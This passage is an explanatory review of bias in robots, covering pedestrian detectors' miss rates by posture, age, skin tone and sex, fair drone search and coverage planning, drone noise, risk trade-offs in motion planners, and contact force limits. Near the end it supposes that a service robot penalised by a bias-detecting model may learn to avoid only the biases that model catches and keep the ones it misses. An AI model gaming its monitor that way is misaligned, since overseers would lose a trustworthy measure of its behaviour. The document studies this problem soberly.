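Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, audited eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, far more than earlier audits had used. Five were designed for pedestrians, and the other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, one of them with extra training on pedestrians. The photographs came with labels marking 17 joints on each person, which joints were hidden, and the direction the body faced. A program used these labels to classify posture, counting legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs roughly parallel, and arms as bent if at least one elbow bent by 90 degrees or more.

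With the confidence threshold at 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of people on average. Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether distance might explain the differences between postures, since people who are far away look smaller in the image. They repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the right-hand column calculated from the changes they report.

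| Missed more often | Compared with | All pedestrians | Over 110 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Arms straight | Arms bent | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Side-on | Facing the camera | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Side-on | Facing away | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Facing the camera | Facing away | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that size has a negligible effect. But for people seen from the side, the gaps are noticeably wider among larger figures, who are mostly closer to the car. Many of these people are crossing the road in front of it.

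Hidden joints affected detection more than posture did. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, an ear or the nose. The lower joints are typically hidden when someone stands behind a parked car. A bonnet 90 centimetres high hides about half of a tall adult but more than 80 per cent of a child of 1.10 metres, so the detector may miss children more often even if it detects equally hidden adults and children at the same rate.

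All these differences are statistically significant, but with almost 195,000 people even a trivial difference would be. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's *h*, which does not depend on the number of people. For two miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ it is

*h* = 2 arcsin √*m*₁ − 2 arcsin √*m*₂.

The effect size is about 0.55 for hidden ankles and between 0.07 and 0.16 for the average posture gaps. The posture gaps are real in this dataset, but small by the usual convention, which treats 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. They also overlap with occlusion, since a person standing side-on hides one arm and one leg behind the body. An obstacle that hides an ankle usually hides the knee too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one joint.

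The confidence threshold changed the gaps considerably. For the larger general-purpose version of YOLOv12, the gap between people with their legs together and everyone else was 4.6 points with no threshold, 12.1 at 0.25 and 15.7 at 0.75. An engineer who raises the threshold to stop a robot from braking for shadows could triple the disadvantage for people standing still.

Posture changes from moment to moment, but some people adopt certain postures more often than others. The man with the stick takes short steps. If his legs are together in 70 per cent of images and a brisk walker's in 30 per cent, a gap of 6.8 points in miss rate between the postures would make his miss rate about 2.7 points higher than the brisk walker's. This is a guess about how he walks, since the audit did not label age.

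### Children

The evidence on children is older and the gaps are larger. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled 589 pedestrians in a standard test set and compared the published results of 33 detection methods. All 24 methods with overall miss rates below 30 per cent missed children more often than adults, by about 7 percentage points on average, while the average difference across all 33 methods was about 4 points. Only about 41 of the pedestrians (7 per cent) were children. Because every method was tested on the same children, a few difficult photographs would have affected all the results, which makes the agreement among the methods less impressive.

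Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on four sets of driving photographs with 591 children and 19,524 adults. They first circulated the paper in August 2023 as *Unveiling the Blind Spots* and published the final version in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised figures, the detectors missed about 44 per cent of the children and 24 per cent of the adults on average, and all eight missed children more often than adults. The difference was 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night, although the night photographs contained only about 70 children.

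How fair a detector seems to children depends on whether its miss rates for children and adults are compared by difference or by ratio. PRNet, the least accurate of the eight detectors, missed 61 per cent of children and 44 per cent of adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 27 and 5 per cent. The gap in percentage points is similar, but PRNet is 1.4 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, and Cascade R-CNN more than five times. A company that chose PRNet for its lower ratio would endanger more children and more adults. In Brandão's audit, the best method likewise missed children nearly twice as often as adults, yet still found more children than the next-best method.

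Much of the gap probably comes from size. In a simple camera, a person's height in the image is

*y* = *fH* / *Z*,

where *H* is the person's real height, *Z* the distance and *f* the focal length in pixels. With *f* at 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres who is 20 metres away is about 88 pixels tall, while a child of 1.10 metres is 55 pixels tall, the same as an adult 32 metres away. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. This fits the explanation but does not establish how much of the gap size accounts for. Brandão used only people in near view, which reduces the effect, and still found a gap.

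Controlling for size helps to identify the cause, but it leaves part of the harm out of the measurement. It compares the child at 20 metres with an adult at 32 metres, whereas a car approaching a crossing has to brake for both at the same distance. Labelling only people at least 50 pixels tall, as Li and colleagues did, has a related effect. With the camera above, such an audit would exclude adults beyond 35 metres and children beyond 22, so the children in it would be closer on average than the adults. The gap at equal distances may therefore be larger than 20 points.

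The small number of children also limits what the other comparisons can establish. The average age gap was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 points) and in rain (21.6 points). Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that rain might reduce the bias, because three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant gap in wet weather. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests that the rain photographs contained only 20 children. With so few, even a large gap may fail to reach significance.

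### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, asked online workers to sort pedestrians in American driving photographs into lighter and darker skin types. They then tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, using average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises more false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by 75 per cent to count as a match, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 50 per cent, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were thus almost equally good at finding the two groups, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

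An inaccurate box can make a robot misjudge how far away a person is, because some systems estimate distance from the point where the person's feet touch the ground. Suppose a camera with the focal length above is 1.5 metres off the ground and an adult is standing 20 metres away. If the box leaves out the lowest 25 of the adult's 88 pixels, the box still passes the 50 per cent test, but the system places the adult at 30 metres. A robot that also measures distance with lidar, which uses laser pulses, could correct the error.

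Wilson and colleagues checked whether partly hidden people or time of day explained the gap. When they excluded partly hidden people, the gap was slightly larger, with scores of 74.6 for lighter-skinned people and 62.1 for darker-skinned people. When they separated day from night, one detector did worse on darker-skinned people in daylight but better on them at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite this work as evidence of lower precision for darker skin in low light, which is the opposite of the night result, though that result rests on only 15 darker-skinned people. The main result is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their scores for darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They put some trust in the gap because it recurred across detectors and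 training runs, and also when they evaluated on the larger training set, which contained 789 darker-skinned people.

The first version of the audit by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed 38.6 per cent of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1 per cent of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of 7.5 points. King's College London publicised this figure in its press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Almost all of the gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 39 per cent of darker-skinned pedestrians but only 8 and 11 per cent of lighter-skinned ones, respectively. The average gap for the other six was a quarter of a point.

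The skin-tone gap is gone in the final version. YOLOX's daytime miss rate for darker-skinned people is now 4.0 per cent instead of 35.5, and RetinaNet's is 4.3 instead of 35.2, while the figures for the other six detectors barely changed. On average, the detectors now miss lighter-skinned people 0.44 percentage points more often, and Li and colleagues describe the overall performance as balanced. An intermediate version still listed skin tone among the significant biases, although the same list of findings gave the gap as 0.44 points. As late as September 2025, the press release gave the old figure without a correction.

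The corrected result agrees with that of Wilson and colleagues. Both audits used photographs from the same collection, and Li and colleagues reused the existing skin-tone labels. Neither audit found much difference between skin-tone groups at a 50 per cent overlap threshold. Together they give little support to the claim that standard pedestrian detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. Establishing whether detectors locate them less precisely would take a larger set of photographs.

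Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 images and trained a detector to find their faces. It missed Black people's faces more often than those of Asian, Indian and White people, although the test images were equally difficult for each group. When trained without Indian faces, for example, it missed 13.5 per cent of Black faces and between 8 and 11 per cent of faces in the other groups. The labels came from one annotator. The finding matters for a service robot that looks for faces to decide whom to greet or serve. It is less relevant to a car, which has to find whole bodies, often from behind.

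### Sex

Studies disagree on whether detectors miss women or men more often, but the differences are mostly small. In Brandão's audit, 24 of the 33 methods missed women more often, by an average of about one point, which was not significant. Li and colleagues also found that women were missed more often, with an overall gap of 1.2 points. There was practically no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. The gap was significant for six of the eight detectors and ranged from 0.2 to 6.1 points. The face detector that Moussi and colleagues trained missed more men's faces (27 per cent) than women's (24 per cent).

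These findings are compatible if sex itself has little effect on detection and the differences come from factors that tend to accompany it. At night these might include clothing, distance from the street lamps, or whether people walk alone. Nobody matched the men and women in the night photographs on these factors, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. The gap still matters because pedestrians depend most on the car's perception at night, when drivers and passengers see poorly.

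### Too few examples in training

A plausible explanation for why a detector misses one group more often still has to be tested by an experiment that changes the training. People usually suspect that the training photographs contained too few members of the group. King's College London called the shortage of dark-skinned people in the training photographs a major cause of the 7.5-point gap, but the gap disappeared when the results were revised.

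Wilson and colleagues trained a detector on photographs containing about three and a half times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so errors on the larger group counted for more in total. To offset this, they gave each darker-skinned person three times the weight. Under the 75 per cent requirement, the score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3 and that for lighter-skinned people from 59.8 to 63.4. Most of the gap between the groups remained. The gap varied by a few points between repeated runs, so its small reduction may be chance.

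Moussi and colleagues left one group at a time out of the training data while keeping the number of images constant. When trained without Black faces, the detector missed 16.5 per cent of them, two to three points more than when it trained without Asian or Indian faces. The lack of examples therefore raised the miss rate, but Black faces had the highest miss rate even when the training data included them. Leaving out men raised their miss rate from 27 to 29 per cent.

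Extra training can also reduce the disadvantage for some groups while increasing it for others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave the smaller YOLOv12 model further training on street photographs. With the threshold at 0.75, the gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap for people with straight arms fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between people seen side-on and people facing away grew from 7.7 to 11.5. A developer who checked only legs and arms would have missed this increase.

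There is less evidence of this kind for children. Brandão pointed out that only 18 per cent of the French population was under 15 and that children are at school for much of the day, so street photographs naturally contain few of them. Li and colleagues varied the number of adults in their test data between 20 and 80 per cent of the original, and the age gap stayed about the same. The imbalance in the test photographs is therefore unlikely to have produced the gap. Imbalance in the training data could still have done so, because they did not retrain the detectors.

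### Unusual postures and mobility aids

Brandão suggested that children are harder to recognise, whatever their size, because their posture varies as they run, sit down and bend to pick things up. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that miss rates differed with posture, which makes this more plausible, but they compared ordinary walking and standing positions. A person in a wheelchair is lower than most standing adults, has bent knees, and may have wheels in front of the legs. In the audit, detectors missed people with bent knees less often and people with hidden legs more often, so we can't predict from these results how well a detector would recognise someone with both.

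None of the five audits labels wheelchairs, walking frames or white canes. Li and colleagues left out disability because it is hard to identify consistently in photographs from a vehicle. Many disabilities are hard to identify this way, but a wheelchair is easier to see than a person's age. An audit could label the aid without recording the person's diagnosis. It would need many photographs, or volunteers who agree to be photographed, since even children made up only 3 per cent of the pedestrians with age labels.

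### The physics of the sensor

No amount of training can recover a signal that never reached the sensor. In clear air, the energy that a lidar receives from a surface that fills its beam is proportional to

*ρ* / *R*²,

where *ρ* is the share of light that the surface reflects and *R* is the distance. The greatest distance at which the lidar can register a surface therefore grows with the square root of *ρ*. If a unit can just register a surface that reflects 80 per cent of its light at 200 metres, it can register one that reflects 10 per cent at only about 71 metres. For a car on a fast road at 100 kilometres an hour, the difference amounts to more than four seconds of warning. For a delivery robot that can stop within 1.4 metres, it hardly matters.

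A coat's colour is a poor guide to how well it reflects lidar pulses. Most lidars use near-infrared light, which some black dyes reflect well and others absorb almost completely. Skin pigment absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, and clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body, so clothing is a likelier source of unequal lidar detection than skin colour. If so, people who wear certain fabrics, perhaps as part of a uniform or religious dress, would be at a disadvantage.

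Other sensors have different weaknesses. A thermal camera detects the contrast between a warm body and its surroundings, and that contrast can disappear on a hot afternoon. A depth camera that projects infrared patterns gets little light back from cloth that absorbs infrared, and sunlight can hide the pattern.

All this is inferred from optics, not from a measured gap in outcomes. The five audits used ordinary photographs, so they provide no miss rates for lidar, thermal or depth sensors. Brandão noted in 2019 that lidar was the most common sensor in autonomous vehicles and called for further study of it, since a detector trained on lidar data can also inherit bias from its examples.

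### From a missed image to a collision

Failing to detect a child in one image need not change what a robot does. The robot may already be slowing down for the adult who is holding the child's hand, or it may stop for an obstacle that it cannot classify. It may also detect the child in a later image. A car that is driving at 10 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7.1 metres to stop. If it takes ten images a second and a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead, then, ignoring processing time, it has 23 images in which to detect the child and still stop in time, but only two if the child steps out from behind a van 9 metres ahead.

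In the final figures of Li and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN missed 4.5 per cent of adults and 25.6 per cent of children by day. If misses in successive images were independent, it would miss 0.2 per cent of adults and 6.5 per cent of children in two images in a row. Over 23 images, it would almost never miss the same person every time. At 9 metres, much smaller differences in miss rates also matter. With miss rates of 10 per cent for people facing the car and 13 per cent for people side-on, the chance of missing someone twice would be 1.0 per cent for the first group and 1.7 per cent for the second.

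The true figures could be better, because people 9 metres away are large in the image, or much worse, because a detector that misses someone in one frame tends to miss them in the next. Most audits use separate photographs, so they do not show whether a detector that misses one child in four misses the same children every time or different ones in each image.

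## Simulations of planning and control: who waits, who bears the risk

A robot that detected everyone equally well could still treat people unequally, because it also has to choose where to go first, how close to pass and how hard to push. Researchers study these choices mainly in simulation, where a robot can try thousands of routes without endangering anyone. A planner that uses only data about places can favour one age or ethnic group, because people of different ages and ethnicities tend to live in different places.

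### A rescue drone over Oxford

In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone searching Oxford for survivors of a disaster such as an earthquake. The drone takes off from a fire station in the city centre and has to return there to recharge. They used 2011 census data on the number of residents in each part of the city and their age, ethnicity and sex. In the first simulation, the drone thoroughly searched the 400 map cells around its base, about one square kilometre, because the centre is densely populated.

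Central Oxford is full of students, so more than half of the people the drone found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15 per cent of the city's population. These figures imply that the drone was more than five times as likely to find a resident in that age group as one outside it. Older people live further out and further apart. Brandão and colleagues point out that young, healthy survivors could arguably wait longer for help, yet the search began with them. They designed this search pattern as an illustration, and a real rescue service might well do better. Still, a base in the centre and a preference for crowded areas were enough to produce the bias.

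To say what a fair path would be, they translated several philosophical principles into formulas. Let *A* be a person's group, such as an age band, and let *Y* = 1 mean that the drone finds the person. Demographic parity requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *i*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *j*)

for all groups *i* and *j*. This is equivalent to requiring that the people found have the same mix of groups as the city. A path that finds ten people in the right proportions satisfies the condition as well as one that finds ten thousand, so the planner also needs a second goal, the number of people found.

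Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, permits inequalities only to the extent that they benefit the worst-off. When it is applied to places, the planner maximises the number of visits to the least-visited region. For groups, Brandão and colleagues describe the goal as maximising the chance of being found for the group least likely to be found. But their formula maximises the smallest group's share of the people found, which can lead to a very different path.

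In a town with 9,000 younger and 1,000 older residents, suppose one path finds 2,700 younger and 300 older people, which is 30 per cent of each group. Another finds 300 younger and 200 older people, or 3.3 and 20 per cent. The formula ranks the second path higher because older people make up 40 per cent of those found, compared with 10 per cent on the first, even though the second path finds fewer people in both groups. A planner that maximised the lower of the two groups' chances of being found would choose the first path. A developer who wants to help the worst-off should therefore compare each group's chance of being found, not its share of the people found.

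Other principles suit other robots. A sufficientarian rule sets a minimum, such as a 10 per cent chance for every group, and Brandão and colleagues suggest a similar rule for waiting times in a city with driverless taxis. A prioritarian rule gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The researchers consider this close to the ethics of disaster response, where one accepted principle is to help those at greatest risk first. Even demographic parity falls short of that principle, because it gives a healthy student and a frail pensioner the same chance.

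### What parity costs

Brandão and colleagues then looked for paths on which the drone would find many people, with an age mix close to the city's. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random paths and repeatedly varies and recombines the better ones. The result was a Pareto front, a set of paths on which the drone cannot find more people without moving further from the city's age mix. Between 17 and 22 per cent of the people found on these paths were aged 20 to 24, so the drone was about 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely to find someone of that age as anyone else.

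Along the front, fairer paths found fewer people, because the drone had to fly further to reach scattered older residents. The study plots this trade-off as a curve and gives no single figure for it. No path achieved exact parity, but the path at the efficient end of the front found about 33,000 people, slightly more than the thorough search of the centre, and came much closer to the city's age mix. It passed through crowded neighbourhoods of both younger and older people. Most of the original bias therefore came from a poor search pattern, not from efficiency. Greater fairness reduced the number of people found only after the planner had corrected that pattern.

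Standard planning methods have difficulty with this kind of fairness. Algorithms such as A*, which robots widely use to plan routes across a map, add up a separate penalty for each cell and choose the route with the lowest total. Parity cannot be divided into separate penalties for each cell, because whether the next street improves the mix depends on whom the drone has already found. A flight over a student quarter and then a retirement district may match the city's age mix perfectly, although each district alone is far from it. If the planner penalises every cell that differs from the city average, it will avoid both districts.

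When Brandão and colleagues made this substitution, the most efficient path found about as many people as before, but it was twice as far from parity and again favoured the young. An algorithm that guarantees the lowest total cost would still have solved the wrong problem. The researchers warn that users who know about such a guarantee may trust the system's fairness too much.

A badly chosen target can also do harm. When the planner's target was equal numbers of men and women, the drone found fewer of both than it did under demographic parity. Equal shares for all age or ethnic groups were impossible because the city's population is too uneven. When the planner matched the city's ethnic mix, the path was still biased by age and sex.

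### Waiting for a robot that eventually reaches everyone

Some robots have to visit every part of an area, for example to search, map or clean it. Engineers call this coverage planning. The robot eventually reaches everyone, so people's outcomes can differ only in how long they wait. Brandão simulated such robots in *Socially Fair Coverage* (2021), which his research group summarises in Civic and Responsible AI's *Robots, safety, and bias*. Classical coverage algorithms, especially those designed to minimise average waiting time, produced biases that followed the residential segregation of social groups.

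For example, suppose a drone needs one hour to search each of two districts. The dense one has 900 residents, of whom 90 are old, and the sparse one has 100, of whom 60 are old. If we assume for simplicity that everyone waits until the drone has finished their district, the average wait is 66 minutes when it searches the dense district first and 114 minutes when it searches the sparse one first. An algorithm that minimises the average wait therefore starts with the dense district, and older people wait 84 minutes on average while younger people wait 63.

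If the order were reversed, older people would wait 96 minutes and others 117, but both groups would wait longer than under the original order. The original order is better even for older people in this town because most of them live in the dense district. If the dense district had 50 older residents and the sparse one 90, older people would do better with the sparse district first, and the two groups' interests would conflict. A developer can't tell from the size of the gap alone which of these situations the robot is in.

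If the search stops early, unequal waiting times can also determine who receives help at all. If the battery of the drone in the example fails after the first hour, the drone will have reached 95 per cent of younger people but only 60 per cent of older people. Brandão's remedy was an algorithm that minimises the accumulated unfairness at every point in time. It computed paths 200 times faster than existing evolutionary algorithms, and the resulting coverage was faster overall, with fair waiting times across several social groups.

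The same thing happens outside robotics when an algorithm optimises a total. Rahmattalabi et al. (2019) studied algorithms that try to cover as many members of a social network as possible, and found that without fairness constraints they tended to cover members of marginalised groups less well. Uncertainty could increase the loss in total coverage from correcting this, which is a concern for planning searches after an earthquake, when much is uncertain. *Fair and Efficient Ride Scheduling A Preference Driven Approach* gives the example of a shared vehicle whose route minimises the passengers' total waiting and travel time but makes the journey longer for some of them.

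### Noise under the flight paths

Noise from delivery drones affects people who never ordered anything. In *Noise and Environmental Justice in Drone Fleet Delivery Paths* (2023), Zhou and Brandão simulated drone fleets using real population data. According to Civic and Responsible AI, noise rose rapidly with fleet size, and hotspots loud enough to annoy people and interfere with their activities extended far beyond the warehouses and charging stations. A company that considered only the residents next to its depots would therefore overlook many of those affected.

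Part of the explanation is probably that efficient routes overlap. If a single flight an hour produces an average noise level of *L*₁ decibels at someone's home, *n* similar flights an hour produce

*L* = *L*₁ + 10 log₁₀ *n*.

Ten flights along one corridor expose the people below to a noise level 10 decibels higher than if each flight took a different corridor. Most listeners perceive a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness.

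It is less obvious whether a city should spread the flights. Suppose each of the ten corridors has 100 residents, and the noise highly annoys one in five of them if every flight uses their corridor, but one in 25 if the flights are spread across all ten. Concentrating the flights then highly annoys 20 people, while spreading them highly annoys 40, so a planner that minimises the number of highly annoyed people would send every drone over the same 100 residents. Henry, Guitart and colleagues (2025), in *Delivery route optimization for network efficiency (DRONE)*, assess a route network by the estimated number of highly annoyed people, the average delivery distance and the number of places where routes cross. None of these three measures shows whether the noise always falls on the same people.

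Zhou and Brandão's own algorithm balanced noise across the city, but they also discuss the limits of purely technical solutions. They argue that careless development and regulation of drone fleets could add to the disadvantages of poor and marginalised communities. This may happen unintentionally if, for example, companies build warehouses where land is cheap and the busiest flight corridors begin there.

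Flight altitude involves a similar trade-off. Costa Samaras of Carnegie Mellon University explains in Inside Climate News' *Drone Delivery Could Cut Pollution. Can Communities Live With the Noise?* that flying faster and lower can help maximise the environmental benefits of drone delivery but can also make the aircraft louder and more disruptive. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a drone that descends from 80 metres to 40 becomes about 6 decibels louder for the person directly below. Drone deliveries may soon be frequent. DroneLife's *drone noise* page reported in November 2026 that Zipline has proposed up to 130,000 deliveries a day in Arizona, around the clock, or up to about 90 a minute on average.

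### Cost weights and hard limits

Within a chosen route, a motion planner decides how the robot will move over the next few seconds. These decisions distribute the risk of a collision. Replacing the closeness penalty in the delivery robot's cost function with collision risk gives

*J* = *T* + *wR*,

where *T* is the time a path takes in seconds and *R* is the probability of a collision. The weight *w* is in effect an exchange rate between time and danger. With *w* at 1,000, the planner accepts up to 0.2 percentage points of additional collision risk to save two seconds. With *w* at 1,000,000, it accepts two in a million. Hardly any company would announce the first rate as its policy, but an engineer could arrive at it while trying to stop a robot from hesitating too much.

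A hard limit allows no such exchange, because it excludes every path that breaks it, however much time the path would save. Engineers use hard limits for things like the maximum steering angle or the minimum distance from a person. These limits can also affect people unequally. For example, a robot 50 centimetres wide might have to keep at least 70 centimetres away from people on a pavement 1.8 metres wide. A walker who takes up 50 centimetres leaves a gap of 80, so the robot can pass. A wheelchair user who takes up 70 leaves a gap of only 60, so the robot has to stop, possibly in the wheelchair user's way. The engineer set the limit to protect people, but it makes wheelchair users wait more often.

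If a path puts more than one person at risk, the planner also needs a rule for combining the risks. In the following example, a robot has to choose between two paths past the same two people.

| | Risk to first person | Risk to second person | Total | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Path B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 7% | 3.5% |

A planner that minimises the total risk chooses path A, while one that minimises the largest individual risk, in the spirit of Rawls, chooses path B. A planner that minimises the total plus *λ* times the largest risk chooses A if *λ* is below two-thirds and B if it is above. A hard limit of 4 per cent per person excludes A. A limit of 6 per cent permits both paths, so the cost function determines the choice. A limit of 3 per cent excludes both, and the robot needs a fallback such as braking.

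There is a good argument for path A, which leads to about six people being hit over 100 such encounters instead of seven. If people are equally likely to be in either position, each has an average risk of 3 per cent under A and 3.5 per cent under B, so A is safer for everyone in the long run. But this argument depends on people changing places. If the second person is nearly always a cyclist, because cyclists ride where the robot tends to swerve, then cyclists repeatedly bear a risk of 5 per cent while pedestrians benefit, and the rule for adding up risks has produced an indirect value. A table of risks for one encounter doesn't show this, but an engineer can check for it by recording who was in each position over many simulated encounters.

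The figures in the table also treat all collisions as equally bad. Suppose a collision with a pedestrian counts as 0.9 on a scale of harm, and one with the occupant of another car as 0.2. If the pedestrian is the first person, the total expected harm is 0.019 on path A and 0.0385 on path B. If the pedestrian is the second person, A's total rises to 0.047 while B's stays at 0.0385, so B now has the lower total. In each case, the path with the lower total also has the lower maximum expected harm to any one person. Two planners that combine risks by different rules can therefore choose the same path once they account for how badly a collision would injure each person, and the estimate of injury then affects the choice more than the rule does.

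Errors in perception can undermine even a rule meant to protect the person at greatest risk. If the detector gives the second person only a 50 per cent probability of being real, the planner may halve that person's calculated risk, to 2.5 per cent on path A and 1.75 per cent on path B. The largest calculated risk is then 2.5 per cent for A and 3.5 per cent for B, so the planner chooses A, where the second person actually faces a 5 per cent risk. Such errors could recur for a group that detectors recognise with less confidence.

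Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue instead that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by driving more slowly near cyclists, so it doesn't discriminate between people. In their view, claims compete only when a collision is unavoidable or a risky manoeuvre sets a passenger's safety against someone else's. For these cases they propose that experts identify in advance which facts matter morally, such as that a pedestrian is a child, and build them into the car's decision rules.

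Most journeys harm nobody, as Evans and colleagues say, but a car that leaves slightly less room for cyclists than for pedestrians could satisfy each person's claim to safety on any particular day and still hit more cyclists over several million journeys. They discuss a similar case, an imaginary machine that gives coffee to young men but never to old women, although it has no concept of age or sex. Whether ordinary driving contains such patterns is an empirical question that their proposal would not answer, because it concerns what the car should do about differences that experts have already recognised as important. Weights chosen this way would be a policy, and any indirect values would lie in what the experts had not thought of.

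### How hard a robot pushes

Robots that work next to people or care for them sometimes have to touch them, and other robots touch people by accident. Standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, therefore limit the force of contact for different parts of the body. The controller stays within these limits mainly by restricting the robot's speed.

The physics shows why one speed limit can affect people differently. If the robot strikes a body part that yields like a spring, the peak force is approximately

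*F* = *v* √(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ,

where *v* is the speed of approach, *k* the stiffness of the tissue, *m*ᵣ the moving mass of the robot and *m*ₕ the mass of the person. The formula follows from setting the energy of the impact, ½*μv*², equal to the energy stored in the compressed tissue, *F*²/(2*k*).

A robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, travelling at 25 centimetres per second, hits a person with a peak force of about 117 newtons if the person is a 70-kilogram adult and 102 newtons if the person is a 20-kilogram child, assuming a contact stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The child is slightly safer by this measure but more likely to fall if robot and person then move on together, because the child moves at 8.3 centimetres per second and the adult at 3.1. Stiffness also varies between people, and the force doubles where a thin layer of tissue over bone makes the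 stiffness four times as high.

A person's height determines where the robot makes contact. An arm that moves 1.2 metres above the ground may hit a standing adult in the chest but a wheelchair user in the face. If the controller uses the force limit for the chest because its designers pictured standing workers, it will allow a dangerous speed. A limit based on the pain thresholds of healthy, working-age volunteers would also be a poor guide for an 85-year-old with fragile skin. Designers could lower the limit for everybody, but since force is proportional to speed, halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed.

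*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of diversity in human-robot interaction research, found no work on how people's body size, shape and other physical characteristics affect these interactions. It gives the example of a tall person who has difficulty shaking a small robot's hand.

### Learned assistance and body size

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error which movements earn it the most reward. Engineers don't specify how it should treat people of different shapes, so its behaviour depends heavily on the bodies it practises with. It usually practises in simulation. The simulator *Assistive Gym* (2019), for example, can run thousands of trials in a few hours. The paper introducing it describes models of people with a wide range of body shapes, weights and impairments as an advantage of simulation.

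In *Bias and Performance Disparities in Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Evans, Leonetti and Brandão used an assistive robotics simulation. According to Civic and Responsible AI, the robot's performance differed between simulated people with different waist circumferences. The researchers attributed this to unbalanced training, in which the robot practised less with some bodies than with others, and to the task itself, which can be harder with some bodies however much the robot practises.

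The causes need different remedies. To tell them apart, a developer could train the same robot in three ways and compare the results, as in this invented example.

| Training | Success with narrower waists | Success with wider waists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten trials with narrower waists | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Equal numbers of trials | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| A separate robot for each group | 91% | 82% | 9 points |

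Balancing the trials removes 12 of the 20 points, so unbalanced training caused more than half of the gap. The remaining difference is about the same even when each robot practises with only one group, so more data of the same kind would probably not remove it. An engineer might instead try a longer arm, a different starting position or more time for the task. This kind of difficulty depends on the task, the person's body and the robot together, so a company that calls it inherent in the task could stop looking for a remedy too soon.

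*Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a humanoid robot, 1.3 metres tall, that learned physical interaction from recordings of people. The researchers varied the size and speed of its human partner by up to 20 per cent in either direction. The success rate was 75.4 per cent at best and 62.7 per cent under the most extreme combination of size and speed. The robot coped better with smaller partners than with larger ones, which the researchers attribute to its height, because a larger partner's hands and shoulders are at awkward heights for it. They present this as evidence that the robot adapts to its own body and doesn't merely imitate. It also means that the robot works less well with tall people, though a taller robot might reverse this gap.

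Some researchers try to correct a robot's bias while it is learning. In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023), a separate model monitored a service robot during training, and the robot received a penalty whenever the model detected biased behaviour. The model detected 39 biased training periods with the penalty and 54 without it, a reduction of 28 per cent. This is encouraging, but the same model determined both the penalties and the count. A robot may learn to avoid the biases that a particular model detects and keep those it misses, so an independent test would be more convincing.

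### Efficiency and sensitive data

Critics of fair planning have a strong case that efficiency is also a value. Anyone a rescue drone fails to find may die, and a representative age mix among the people found will not console that person's family. Brandão and colleagues accept that finding as many people as possible is part of the rescuers' job, but argue that rescuers also have a duty to those at greatest risk, which a count of people found does not reflect. They would therefore show the Pareto front to an emergency manager or policy maker, who could choose a path based on the available supplies and the population's needs.

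This answer moves the decision from a default setting to a person with authority, which is an improvement even if that person chooses the most efficient path. Any remaining inequality is then a deliberate trade-off and no longer an indirect value. But the curve does not determine how many rescues a given gain in fairness is worth. Brandão and colleagues also admit that their measure of unfairness, a statistical distance between two age distributions, may mean little to the people choosing. A manager would probably find it easier to understand that the drone is five times as likely to find a student as anyone else.

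The other main objection is that a planner cannot balance groups unless it knows where they are, so someone has to collect data on age, ethnicity or health, which others may steal or misuse. Brandão and colleagues add that the robot's path could reveal something about the residents, for example if a drone repeatedly detours to one block of flats. They also mention a concern from the machine learning literature that applying different thresholds to different groups could violate anti-discrimination laws.

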